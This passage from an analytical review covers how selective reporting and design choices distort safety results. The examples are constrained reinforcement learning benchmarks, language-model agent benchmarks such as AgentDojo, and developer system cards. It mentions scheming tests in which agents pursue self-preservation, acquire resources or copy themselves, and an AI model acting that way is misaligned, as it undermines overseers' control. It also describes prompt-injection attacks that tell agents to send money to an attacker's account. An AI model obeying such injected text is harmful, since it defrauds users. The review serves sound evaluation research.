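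If costs behave similarly, the 19% could be too low or too high. Suppose three quarters of the agents have a cost of 24.2 and the remaining quarter, whose training went wrong, have a cost of 47.3. The mean is still 30 and the standard deviation is still 10, but three seeds now pass 42% of the time, because they pass whenever none of them falls in the bad quarter. The best of five variants passes 94% of the time. If half the agents had a cost of 20 and half had a cost of 40, three seeds would pass only 12.5% of the time. The first pattern seems especially worrying for safety, because a method that usually works but occasionally fails badly will tend to pass a small test.

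In practice, the five variants also share code and often seeds, so their costs tend to rise and fall together. With this partial correlation, the chance that at least one passes would typically lie between 19% and 66%.

### Choosing the tasks

CRAX shows how easily the choice of tasks can determine which method wins. Tomilin and colleagues ran the seven safe methods and ordinary PPO on eight tasks at three difficulty levels, with ten seeds each. A method won if it earned the most reward among those with an average cost below 25.

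| Method | Wins, level 1 | Wins, level 2 | Wins, level 3 | Safe results, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores cost) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 12% |
| PPOCost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 0 | 0 | 96% |
| PPO-PID | 0 | 0 | 1 | 79% |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| P3O | 2 | 3 | 3 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 1 | 2 | 3 | 83% |
| CRPO | 1 | 2 | 0 | 58% |

No method dominates. At level 1, the eight wins went to six different methods, one of which ignores safety entirely. (On the task where ordinary PPO won, a humanoid robot has to move under a low ceiling, and even an agent that ignores the constraint stayed within the limit.)

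A paper promoting FOCOPS could report Push at all three levels, Goal at level 2, and Circle and Reach at level 3, all of which FOCOPS won. Readers wouldn't learn that on level 1 of a task where a six-legged robot must keep certain feet off the ground, FOCOPS earned a reward of 0.4 while P3O earned 16.6. A paper promoting P3O could instead report eight other combinations of task and level, all of which P3O won. The FOCOPS selection wouldn't look odd, since most of its tasks involve steering a robot around an arena, and a researcher who works on wheeled robots would have a good reason to choose them.

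Chance alone can produce enough wins for selective reporting. If two methods are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of winning any given task, the new method has a 64% chance of winning at least four of eight tasks. The researcher can then report four wins and omit the other tasks. If the researcher had chosen four tasks in advance, the new method would have had about a 6% chance of winning them all.

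*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates selective reporting on a shared collection of datasets for classifying time series. The authors took a deliberately worthless method and picked twenty datasets on which it beat a standard baseline. They don't accuse anyone else of doing this, but they argue that an outsider can't tell whether a researcher chose a subset before or after seeing the results.

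Leaving out a baseline can also make a method look better by comparison. On level 1 of Push, PPO-Lagrangian earns a reward of 26.6, second among the safe methods to FOCOPS, which earns 64.3. A paper that left out FOCOPS could report PPO-Lagrangian as the safe method with the highest reward.

The CRAX wins are less solid than they appear in the table. On level 1 of Goal, FOCOPS earned the most reward of any method, but its cost of 25.1 was just over the limit, so the win went to PPO-Lagrangian, with a cost of 24.9. In a separate experiment with the same settings but three seeds and shorter training, FOCOPS had a cost of 24.8 and would have passed. The results also depend on tuning, since stricter clipping than the default raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Push to 81, more than FOCOPS earned. The finding that "no method dominates" therefore applies to these methods at these settings, although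 better tuning seems unlikely to make one method win everywhere.

### Choosing the checkpoint

The best evidence that selection has affected published rankings comes from research on reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed results on Atari 100k, a benchmark in which agents learn video games from very little practice. They ran five algorithms 100 times each, far more than the handful of runs papers usually report.

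Some papers reported an agent's score at the end of training, while others reported the maximum over training or over several runs. A maximum of noisy scores is biased upward, so the two aren't comparable. Agarwal and colleagues found that this difference explained some of the reported gains of newer algorithms over older ones.

In a safety paper, the equivalent is to report the checkpoint with the lowest cost. Suppose an agent's true cost stays at 30, and the researcher measures it at ten checkpoints, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of the ten measurements will average about 22. With a Lagrangian method, the true cost swings around the limit during training, so the researcher could find a passing checkpoint even without measurement error. As with seeds, choosing the best checkpoint is fine if the researcher tests it again on new episodes and makes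 a claim only about that agent.

Reporting only final results can also hide a method's weaknesses. P3O has the most wins on CRAX, but the wins depend only on the final policies. Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far four of the methods exceeded the cost limit during training at level 1. P3O was the worst of the four on every task but one, and on a humanoid running task its average excess was larger than the limit itself.

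### Interval estimates and the interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues are also the main source of current advice on reporting. They found that the median score across games, then the most common summary, needed 50 to 100 runs to bring its uncertainty down to an acceptable level. They recommend the interquartile mean instead, which is the average of the middle half of the scores pooled from all runs on all tasks. It is less sensitive to outliers than the ordinary mean and needs fewer runs than the median.

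"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends using a stratified bootstrap to compute an interval around every score that summarizes multiple runs. The researcher draws a new set of runs from the existing ones, with replacement and separately for each task, and recomputes the summary score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. The paper also measures the probability that a random run of the new method beats a random run of the old one. On Procgen, a benchmark of randomly generated games, this probability was only 50% to 70% for some claimed improvements, where 50% means no improvement.

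Researchers have started to use these tools in safety papers. Daneshmand and colleagues, for example, plot interquartile means with bootstrap intervals. But the interquartile mean can be dangerous when it summarizes cost. If eight of ten agents have a cost of 10 and two have a cost of 150, the mean is 38, which fails. The interquartile mean discards both failures, so it is 10, which passes comfortably. Ignoring extreme runs is often reasonable for reward, but in a safety test they may be the only unsafe runs.

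A confidence interval around an average doesn't show how much agents differ from run to run. Tanaka and Mahmood point out that the interval gets narrower as a researcher adds runs, even if the agents differ as much as ever. They recommend showing the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs.

### Can anyone afford enough seeds?

The number of seeds needed to compare two methods follows from a standard formula. To detect a true difference of $\Delta$ with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

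$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

seeds. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to reinforcement learning for language models, where the standard deviation between seeds was about 5 percentage points. Defending a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, and defending a gain of 2 points takes about 99. In the cost example above, with a standard deviation of 10, it would take 63 seeds per method to detect a difference of 5 in mean cost.

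Tomilin and colleagues measured how quickly uncertainty shrinks with more seeds in safe reinforcement learning. They trained every method with 20 seeds on the eight level 1 tasks and computed 95% intervals for fewer seeds. The interval extended about 90% of the mean in each direction with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, averaged over tasks, methods, reward and cost. With ten seeds, it extended about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

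These figures roughly indicate when the earlier example is realistic. If they are ordinary *t* intervals and cost varies about as much as the scores overall, a method with a mean cost of 30 would have a standard deviation of about 2 on the easiest tasks and 13 on the hardest. The average of three seeds would almost never fall below a limit of 25 by chance on the easiest tasks, but would do so about a quarter of the time on the hardest.

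Unfortunately, a researcher with three seeds can't reliably tell which situation applies. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. (Henderson and colleagues had the opposite surprise when two groups of five identical runs disagreed.)

In the position paper *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue that rigorous benchmarking usually takes too much computation and that this is unlikely to change. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small, classic tasks and treated the results as ground truth. They then drew 1,000 simulated studies at each of several sample sizes and checked how often the bootstrap intervals were wrong. They conclude that researchers shouldn't trust these intervals in general with fewer than 100 seeds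 per algorithm and task, whereas highly cited papers often use one, three or five. They also conclude that finding the best algorithm can take hundreds or thousands of seeds.

Faster simulators make it practical to run many more seeds for some comparisons. The full CRAX evaluation took two weeks on one GPU, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that the equivalent on Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year. The CRAX evaluation consisted of 1,920 runs (eight methods, 24 combinations of task and level, and ten seeds). Comparing two methods on the eight level 1 tasks with 100 seeds each would take 1,600 runs, which a team with one good GPU could finish in under two weeks. With 1,000 seeds, the same comparison would take about four months, and ranking all eight methods on every combination of task and level would take nearly four years.

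Researchers also tend to use faster simulation for purposes other than running more seeds. For example, the much longer training in CRAX used simulated steps that could have gone to many more seeds on shorter runs. Faster simulation also doesn't speed up experiments on physical robots.

However, checking a method against a fixed limit often takes fewer seeds than ranking methods. In the example with a mean cost of 30, using 30 seeds reduces the chance of a false pass to 0.3%. Separating nearly equal methods can take thousands of seeds, but a safety claim needs that much precision only if the cost is very close to the limit.

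Jordan and colleagues object to benchmarks mainly because a benchmark can show that a method worked without showing why. They recommend more "scientific testing," meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm behaves. In their survey of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, 91% included benchmarking and 35% included such tests. A safety researcher could, for example, pause an agent during training, raise its Lagrange multiplier and count how many updates pass before its cost falls. Even a single run could be informative. But someone deciding whether to deploy an agent also needs to know how often it acts unsafely, so scientific testing can't fully replace a safety benchmark.

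### How common is selective reporting?

Nobody seems to have published an audit that compares safe reinforcement learning papers with their code, or with all the tasks and seeds the researchers ran. It is therefore unknown how often researchers in this field select results without disclosing it.

The closest audit, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), covers robot hands. It reviewed 113 papers and compared some of them with their released code. Two released configurations contradicted their papers about what was randomized during training. In one, the range of random noise was four times as wide as the paper stated, although the README warned that this version didn't reproduce the paper. The review found that only 70 of the 113 papers stated how many trials their success rates came from, though Abuelsamen notes that it may have missed some others that did.

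Broader audits of machine learning also find many mismatches. *ReproBridge* (2026) reports 238 contradictions between papers and their code, found in an analysis assisted by AI agents. No one has checked these by hand, so they aren't an error rate. *SciCoQA* (2026), a benchmark for detecting such discrepancies, excludes mismatched hyperparameters because users can usually configure them. A tool that uses this definition might well miss a changed cost limit.

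Even a perfect comparison of papers with their code would miss most of the selection described here. A repository normally contains the training script but no record of every run. If a researcher trained with ten seeds and reported three, the code would look the same as if they had trained with only three. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) points out that published code can also lack steps behind the reported results.

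*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studied two AI systems that run experiments and write papers about them. Both chose which experiments to report partly by their results on the test data, favoring those with strong test results even if their training or validation results were weak. A language model that tried to detect this and other flaws was 51% accurate with only the finished papers, about the same as guessing, and 74% accurate with the logs and code. Human researchers may select differently, but their readers usually have only the paper, and sometimes the code.

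A paper without logs can at least state its selection rule. Daneshmand and colleagues write that every result uses all the seeds in its batch, with "no post-hoc exclusions." They counted an agent that never reached the required reward as a failure instead of dropping it, and printed the number of successful seeds next to each result. Readers still have to trust that there was no earlier batch, but they know exactly what the researchers are claiming.

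## Safety tests of language-model agents

In constrained reinforcement learning, the simulator counts the unsafe steps. To measure how often a language-model agent does harm when it sends emails or deletes files, a tester must first build a test inbox, write the instructions, pick the tools and decide which actions are harmful. In each of these tasks, the tester can lower the measured rate of unsafe behavior without making the agent safer.

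### One test from start to finish

AgentDojo, a benchmark by researchers at ETH Zurich, is a useful example because many teams have used, modified and criticized it. In one task, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the agent can read files and make transfers in a simulated bank. The tester has planted a prompt injection in the data, meaning an instruction from an imaginary attacker, for example to send money to another account.

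Afterwards, a program inspects the simulated bank. It checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal, according to *AgentDojo*, the documentation for a version of the test in Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal, and utility is the share in which it finished the user's task.

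The choice of tasks affects the attack success rate because an agent can't obey an instruction it never reads. In the AgentDojo runs that *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) examined, the agent encountered the planted instruction in only 1,089 of 2,592 hostile runs, or 42%. If an agent obeyed the instruction in 20% of the runs where it saw it, its attack success rate over all runs would be about 8%. A tester could lower the overall rate further by adding tasks in which the agent rarely opens the file containing the instruction.

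The system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request, can include a reminder to be careful. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) report in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that such reminders reduced unsafe behavior by only 5 to 10% on several benchmarks, which is still enough to change a close ranking. The reminder is a legitimate part of the agent if the product also has it, but otherwise the results apply to an agent that nobody will use.

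A tester can also leave out the scaffold and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are weak evidence of how an agent built on the same model will act. A tester might tell the model in two sentences that a new version will replace it tomorrow, then ask whether it would copy itself. An agent would have to infer the coming replacement from emails, lunch plans and file listings, and it could actually make the copy. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that how well the answers predict an agent's behavior is still an open empirical question.

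In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance in safety scores, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark, which suggests that scaffolds matter little on average. But in all ten GPT-5.2 cases that the paper checked for one scaffold, a restrictive safety prompt from the benchmark suppressed the scaffold's normal operation.

Removing a tool can have a much larger effect. Li and colleagues describe a test of scheming, which here includes self-preservation and acquiring resources, in which the rate fell from 59% to 3% when researchers removed a single tool. An agent without that tool may well be safer in practice, but only if it still lacks the tool when deployed.

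Even a tool's name can affect the results of a safety test. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, ran agents 28,904 times on three benchmarks, changing what the agent saw but not the harmful action or the scoring rule. Agent Security Bench offers agents malicious tools with names like "DNSPoisoning." When the researchers gave these tools harmless names such as "DNSConfiguration," the attack success rate rose by 11.67 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 13.21 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For a few of the tools, the neutral wording also changed the attacker's instruction slightly. When they gave a neutrally named tool an alarming name on the MCPTox benchmark, the rate fell by 11.00 points for GPT-5-mini and 4.11 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

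For GPT-5-mini, the warning conveyed by an alarming name seems to explain only a small part of the effect. On MCPTox, a harmless new name with the same length and capitalization as the alarming one produced 8.54 of the 11.00 points. The score therefore depends partly on arbitrary details of naming. The effect also isn't universal. On AgentDojo, an alarming name changed GPT-4o-mini's attack success rate by only half a point, which is well within chance.

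Some tests use a language model to make up the tools' responses, while others go as far as using a live website. Li and colleagues compare two benchmarks and conclude that more realistic tests expose more unsafe behavior. In OpenAgentSafety, agents use real tools on an isolated computer and behave unsafely in 50 to 86% of vulnerable tasks. In ToolEmu, a language model simulates the tools' responses, and the safest agent fails 23.9% of the time. This comparison is weak evidence because the benchmarks also differ in their tasks, models and graders. Still, some dangers plausibly don't arise in a simple simulation, and an artificial setting may also let a model work out that it is being tested.

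Outdated attacks can also produce a low attack success rate. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* summarizes an exercise in which the US and UK government AI safety institutes developed new attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the measured rate rose from 11% to 81%.

The same thing can happen with defenses. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) built a filter that rewrites tool output to remove suspicious instructions. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, it blocked all the standard attacks. When the researchers added subtler attacks and then an attacker that adapted to the defense, 30% succeeded in total. The researchers deserve credit for trying to break their own filter.

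The grader decides what counts as unsafe, often without a written rule. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 85% include no verifiable requirement. Some give only general goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe," without defining "unsafe."

Even with an exact rule, the tester has to decide how much of an attack must succeed for the agent to count as unsafe. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses a strict rule, which counts an attack only if the agent completes the attacker's goal with the right details, and a relaxed rule, which also counts attempts. An agent that tries to send the attacker money but gets the account number wrong is safe under the strict rule and unsafe under the relaxed one. The paper reports both results, which shows how often the agent attempted the attacker's goal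 without completing it correctly.

If the grader is itself a language model, someone has to check its judgment, and the usual score for this can mislead. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, looked at R-Judge, a set of 571 transcripts on which models practice telling safe behavior from unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe transcripts that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Because 52.7% of the transcripts are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

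$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527}{1 + 0.527} = 0.690$$

and beats five of the 21 real models.

### From 100 scenarios to a single rate

Suppose an agent attempts 100 scenarios. It behaves safely in 70 and unsafely in 10. In the other 20, a tool fails, perhaps because the simulated email server crashes before the agent can act. The reported rate of unsafe behavior depends on how the tester treats those 20 scenarios.

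| Treatment of the 20 tool failures | Calculation | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 10 ÷ 100 | 10% |
| Exclude them | 10 ÷ 80 | 12.5% |
| Count them as unsafe | 30 ÷ 100 | 30% |

Excluding runs in which a tool crashed is reasonable if the crashes are unrelated to the agent's behavior. But if tools crash mostly in long runs, where the agent has more chances to cause harm, the 12.5% harm rate is probably too low. We know for certain only that the rate would have been between 10% and 30% if every tool had worked.

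*AgentBoundary* (2026) excludes missing and unreadable results and separately reports how many runs it could score. The count matters when many results are missing. On the injection benchmark InjecAgent, Wang and colleagues got valid output in as few as 38.7% of cases for one model and in all cases for others. They therefore also calculated each score with all invalid outputs counted as safe, and again with all of them counted as successful attacks. At 38.7% coverage, a 10% attack success rate among valid cases could mean an overall rate anywhere from 4% to 65%.

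Rerunning scenarios can distort the reported rate of unsafe behavior even more. Suppose an agent has an independent 10% chance of behaving unsafely in each run. If the tester reruns only the unsafe scenarios "to rule out a glitch" and keeps the second result, the expected reported rate drops from 10% to 1%. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) includes retry rules and the handling of refusals among the choices researchers should fix in advance.

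The number of attempts has a similar effect. At 10% per attempt, the chance of at least one unsafe outcome in five independent attempts is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

A tester can describe the same agent as unsafe in 10% of attempts or in 41% of scenarios. *BARC-Bench* (2026) makes five attempts at each task and counts the task as safe only if all five are, on the grounds that even one violation can be very damaging.

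The 41% figure is correct only if every scenario is equally risky. If the agent always fails the same 10 scenarios and never fails the other 90, the rate stays at 10% however many attempts it makes. An agent that is slightly unreliable everywhere can have the same average as one with 10 specific weaknesses, which a developer might be able to fix. Publishing the result of every attempt would show which kind of agent was tested.

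The attack success rate also depends on how variations of an attack are counted. *Render Before Reading* combines 130 pairs of user task and attacker's goal with seven attack templates, for 910 trials. If one template always worked and the other six never did, the attack success rate per trial would be 14%, but an attacker who could try all seven would always succeed.

### When an agent is too incapable to cause harm

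An agent that can't use its tools properly will rarely complete an attacker's goal. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports an attack success rate of only 4.2% for the small model Llama 3.1 8B on the easiest AgentDojo tasks. The model also completed only about 25% of users' tasks under attack, so the low attack rate is not by itself evidence of safety. The paper introducing WASP, a test of web agents, calls this "security by incompetence." Li and colleagues report that attacks in WASP partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but many then failed because the agent couldn't finish them.

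Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best safety score of 18 models when Wang and colleagues ran AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks agents to carry out harmful tasks. The score depends on how much of the task the agent completes. Refusals are recorded separately and don't affect it, so an agent that refuses can get the same score as one that agrees but gets nothing done. On InjecAgent, which only requires the agent to take a specific action, Llama 3.1 8B was among the worst. Incompetence doesn't fully explain AgentHarm scores, though, because Mistral Nemo was among the less safe models despite doing even worse than Llama on a test of scientific knowledge.

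Scoring utility alongside safety reveals much of this distortion. An experiment in *CT0* (2026) tested agents on 64 AgentDojo attacks and on 32 tasks without an attack. A guard model checked the agents' actions.

| | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 16 of 64 | 23 of 32 |
| S1 guard | 4 of 64 | 13 of 32 |
| S2 guard | 2 of 64 | 22 of 32 |

If a paper reported only the attack results, both guards would look like great improvements. The user loses 10 of 23 completed tasks with the S1 guard but only one with the S2 guard. A third guard, which follows fixed text-matching rules, blocked every attack but cut the tasks completed under attack from 42 to 18 of 64. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a filter that reduced the success rate of attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10% to zero but cut ordinary utility from 89.5% to 54.4%.

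Safety and utility can also improve together. After further training on following system prompts, Llama 3.1 8B completed more user tasks under attack (32%, up from 25%), while its attack success rate fell from 4.2% to 0.9%. The drop in attack success is therefore hard to attribute to the model becoming less capable.

Low utility can also be ambiguous. In a small test in *aiAuthZ* (2026), Fable 5 resisted all 20 attacks but completed none of the users' tasks during them, though it completed every task when there was no attack. It may have noticed the attacks and stopped, which might be exactly what the user would want. *BARC-Bench* has a separate category, deferral, for agents that stop and ask the user before doing anything unsafe. Another possibility is that the planted text replaced information the agent needed.

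Separate averages for utility and attack success may not show how often an agent does its job safely. In 186 of the hostile runs in *What Counts as the Same Task?*, the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's goal. If an agent has a utility of 70% and an attack success rate of 20%, it could be completing the task without helping the attacker in anywhere from 50% to 70% of runs. Testers could report that share directly.

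*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) instead recalculates the attack success rate for only the runs in which the agent finished its task. Attacks succeeded in 23 of 66 such runs (34.8%) for GPT-5.5 in the Codex scaffold and 15 of 62 (24.2%) for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. The agents were clearly able to act in these runs, but each finished a different set of tasks, so the two rates don't cover the same scenarios.

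AgentHarm has a different safeguard. According to the *AgentHarm Benchmark* leaderboard page, each harmful task has a harmless counterpart, so an agent that refuses everything will also fail the harmless tasks. This only helps if people report results for both kinds of task.

### What fixes and forks did to the scores

Benchmarks are software, and people fix bugs in them, adapt them or maintain their own modified copies, known as forks. The table shows four cases in which a model's score changed along with the benchmark.

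| Change to the benchmark | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench stops forcing attack tools on the agent | GPT-4o | Attack success | 73.58% | 9.25% |
| AgentDojo fixes overwritten data and rigid scoring | GPT-4o | Utility under attack | 60.87% | 72.19% |
| Inspect Evals reimplements AgentDojo | GPT-4o | Attack success | 47.69% | 31.4% |
| Inspect Evals reimplements AgentDojo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Attack success | 7.31% | 8.5% |

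Bhagwatkar and colleagues made the first two changes. In Agent Security Bench, the agent picks the tools it needs for each part of a task. The original software then added the attacker's tools to the selection, even if the agent hadn't chosen them, and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools from the full list, which still included the attacker's, the attack success rate fell by almost 90%.

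The fix makes sense because a prompt injection is supposed to succeed by persuading the agent. But 9.25% may not be the right rate either. The agent now chooses from a list where many of the malicious tools have alarming names, and Karamchandani and colleagues found that such names can lower the rate. The corrected version is worth testing with harmless names.

AgentDojo had two problems that made agents look less useful than they were. In some tasks, the planted text replaced information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so even an agent that ignored the attacker couldn't finish. In others, the scoring was too rigid. One task was to send someone a summary, and the scoring program required the recipient's inbox to contain exactly one more message than before, so an agent that sent the right summary and then a second message failed. Impossible tasks would make defenses that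 lose some utility look worse than they are.

The third case is harder to explain. Inspect Evals ran the same dated version of GPT-4o with the same kind of attack, and the model's utility hardly changed (from 69.07% to 68.8% without attacks, and from 50.08% to 49.4% with them). Yet its attack success rate fell by 16 points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose by about one. The documentation lists some differences, including newer versions of the tasks and different software for running the agent and its tools, but doesn't identify which of them mattered. The new attack success rate for GPT-4o has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Someone who compared the two scores could easily conclude that GPT-4o had become safer.

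The US AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a fork of the AgentDojo benchmark, fixes bugs, removes low-quality tasks and adds new attacker goals to the workspace suite, which covers email, calendars and files. Li and colleagues list 629 security test cases for AgentDojo, while Bhagwatkar and colleagues used 949. Adding eight goals for each of the 40 workspace tasks would produce exactly this difference of 320. If these additions explain the difference, the workspace suite grew from 38% to 59% of the cases, and an average over all cases could change even if the agent's results within each suite stayed the same.

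Inspect Evals now gives every test a version, such as 3-A, and raises the number whenever new scores may not be comparable with old ones (*Task Versioning*). Its *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* warns that people may otherwise credit the model with an improvement that came from a change to the test. Readers can avoid this mistake only if whoever repeats a score also repeats the version number.

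### Do the benchmarks agree with each other?

Li and colleagues surveyed 40 benchmarks of agent safety from 2023 to early 2026 and classified them by six design choices: where the pressure to misbehave comes from, how realistic the environment is, what the agent can do, who or what grades it, whether grading covers single actions or broader patterns, and whether utility counts.

The benchmarks have similar designs. Of the 40, 34 use a simple sandbox, 28 grade by fixed rules, and 24 measure safety without utility. Only six test for dangers that come from the agent itself, such as resisting shutdown. None is designed mainly to test whether an agent behaves consistently across different wordings of the same situation.

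The tests covered twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm measures compliance with harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure vulnerability to prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench measures whether an agent breaks rules under pressure to meet a performance target. The table gives the rate of unsafe behavior for six of the models.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
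|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No result | 92% | 42% | 16% |

To measure agreement between the rankings, Li and colleagues used a statistic called Kendall's $W$. If each of $m$ benchmarks ranks $n$ models, and $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks, then without ties

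$$W = \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average of the sums. $W$ is 1 if all the benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and 0 if every model ends up with the same sum. Four random rankings have an average $W$ of 0.25. Li and colleagues found $W = 0.10$ for the 11 models with complete results, with $p = 0.94$, which means that random rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time. They conclude that there is no evidence of agreement.

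However, benchmarks that measure different risks can disagree. For example, a model can refuse to help a fraudster and still obey an instruction in a web page. The result is a good reason not to treat one benchmark's score as a measure of overall safety, but it doesn't show that any of the four benchmarks is faulty.

Ten of the 11 models scored exactly 0% on InjecAgent, so that benchmark barely ranks them and provides little information for $W$. If tied models share the average of their ranks and $W$ includes the standard correction for ties, $W$ is about 0.19 for the published scores instead of 0.10. With $p$ at about 0.67, this still isn't evidence of agreement.

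The 100% attack success rates on AgentDojo are more puzzling. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model, had a rate of 8.5% in the Inspect Evals version, and both 2026 models in the *aiAuthZ* test had a rate of zero. The three models with 100% rates on AgentDojo resisted every attack on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues argue that the scores reflect a real weakness, because highly capable agents follow all instructions, including the attacker's. They also note that the models rank similarly in most of AgentDojo's suites.

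The scores may also be reversed. Li and colleagues calculated the attack success rate as 1 minus the "security" score. The Inspect Evals documentation describes security as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but also labels it "targeted attack success rate" in parentheses, which is the opposite. If a high security score in the output actually meant that attacks succeeded, the subtraction would have turned a 0% attack success rate into 100%. The suites would rank the models similarly either way, so comparing those rankings can't rule out a reversal. Llama 4 Maverick's results are some evidence against one, because correcting for a reversal would drop its attack success rate on AgentDojo to 8%, although it was by far the most vulnerable model on InjecAgent.

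The main result could depend on the direction of the AgentDojo scores. If they are reversed, $W$ rises to about 0.56 and $p$ falls to about 0.01, largely because Grok 4.20 becomes the least safe of the 11 models on all four benchmarks. The benchmarks would then agree more than chance can easily explain. Li and colleagues released summaries of the results but not the full logs, which were about 700 megabytes. The transcript of a single supposedly successful attack on GPT-5.4 would probably show which direction is correct.

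Wang and colleagues provide a partial check by comparing 18 older models on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, which also ranked the models differently. They had earlier found an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm in seven models, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so both agreement and disagreement between benchmarks call for caution when few models are tested.

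Wang and colleagues found that two tests of a similar risk agreed. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, they found a correlation of 0.72 between safety on AgentHarm and resistance to a separate set of disguised harmful requests, though the interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. This gives developers some reason to trust AgentHarm as a test of misuse risk, but they would need a different benchmark for prompt injection.

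## What AI developers report about their own safety tests

When a company releases a language model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model, the tests the company ran and the risks it found. Safety claims about commercial agents often come from these cards. The developer chooses the tests, the model version and the settings, and often keeps the tests private. As the previous section described, prompts, tools and graders can all change a score, and outsiders can't rerun a private test to find out by how much.

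Anthropic ran most of the tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted users can use Mythos, which blocks fewer. Anthropic also saves snapshots of the model during training and keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. A score for "the model" could therefore come from several different systems. Anthropic's rule is to test the final snapshot unless it states otherwise, and to note whether it tested Fable or Mythos.

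A developer's testing choices can also make its product look less safe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards the company applies in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Customers get the model with those safeguards, so the product may be safer than the score suggests.

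A card can also report a result in detail without making clear what limit applies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but complained that readers can't tell what score would have reached it. Developers can also change their thresholds, much as researchers can change the cost limit in constrained reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August makes such changes easy to find, with separate headings for updated thresholds on biological and chemical weapons and on the automation of AI research.

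### Changes from one card to the next

Anthropic published at least seven system cards in 2026, and OpenAI released several models. The table lists some changes that affect comparisons between models.

| Date | Developer | Change | How a reader would learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 24 | Anthropic | Updated test of whether a model can run a covert influence campaign | Opus 5 card calls the test "updated" |
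| September 1 | Anthropic | "Live bug bounty across surfaces" no longer in the contents list | By comparing contents lists |
| September 9 | OpenAI | Clarified which alignment tests it built after training GPT-6 Astra | Change log, six days after release |
| September 22 | Anthropic | Added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents | Release page for Opus 5.5 |
| November 9 | Anthropic | Section on sandbox escapes, absent from the September 1 contents list | Section heading in the Mythos 5.2 card |

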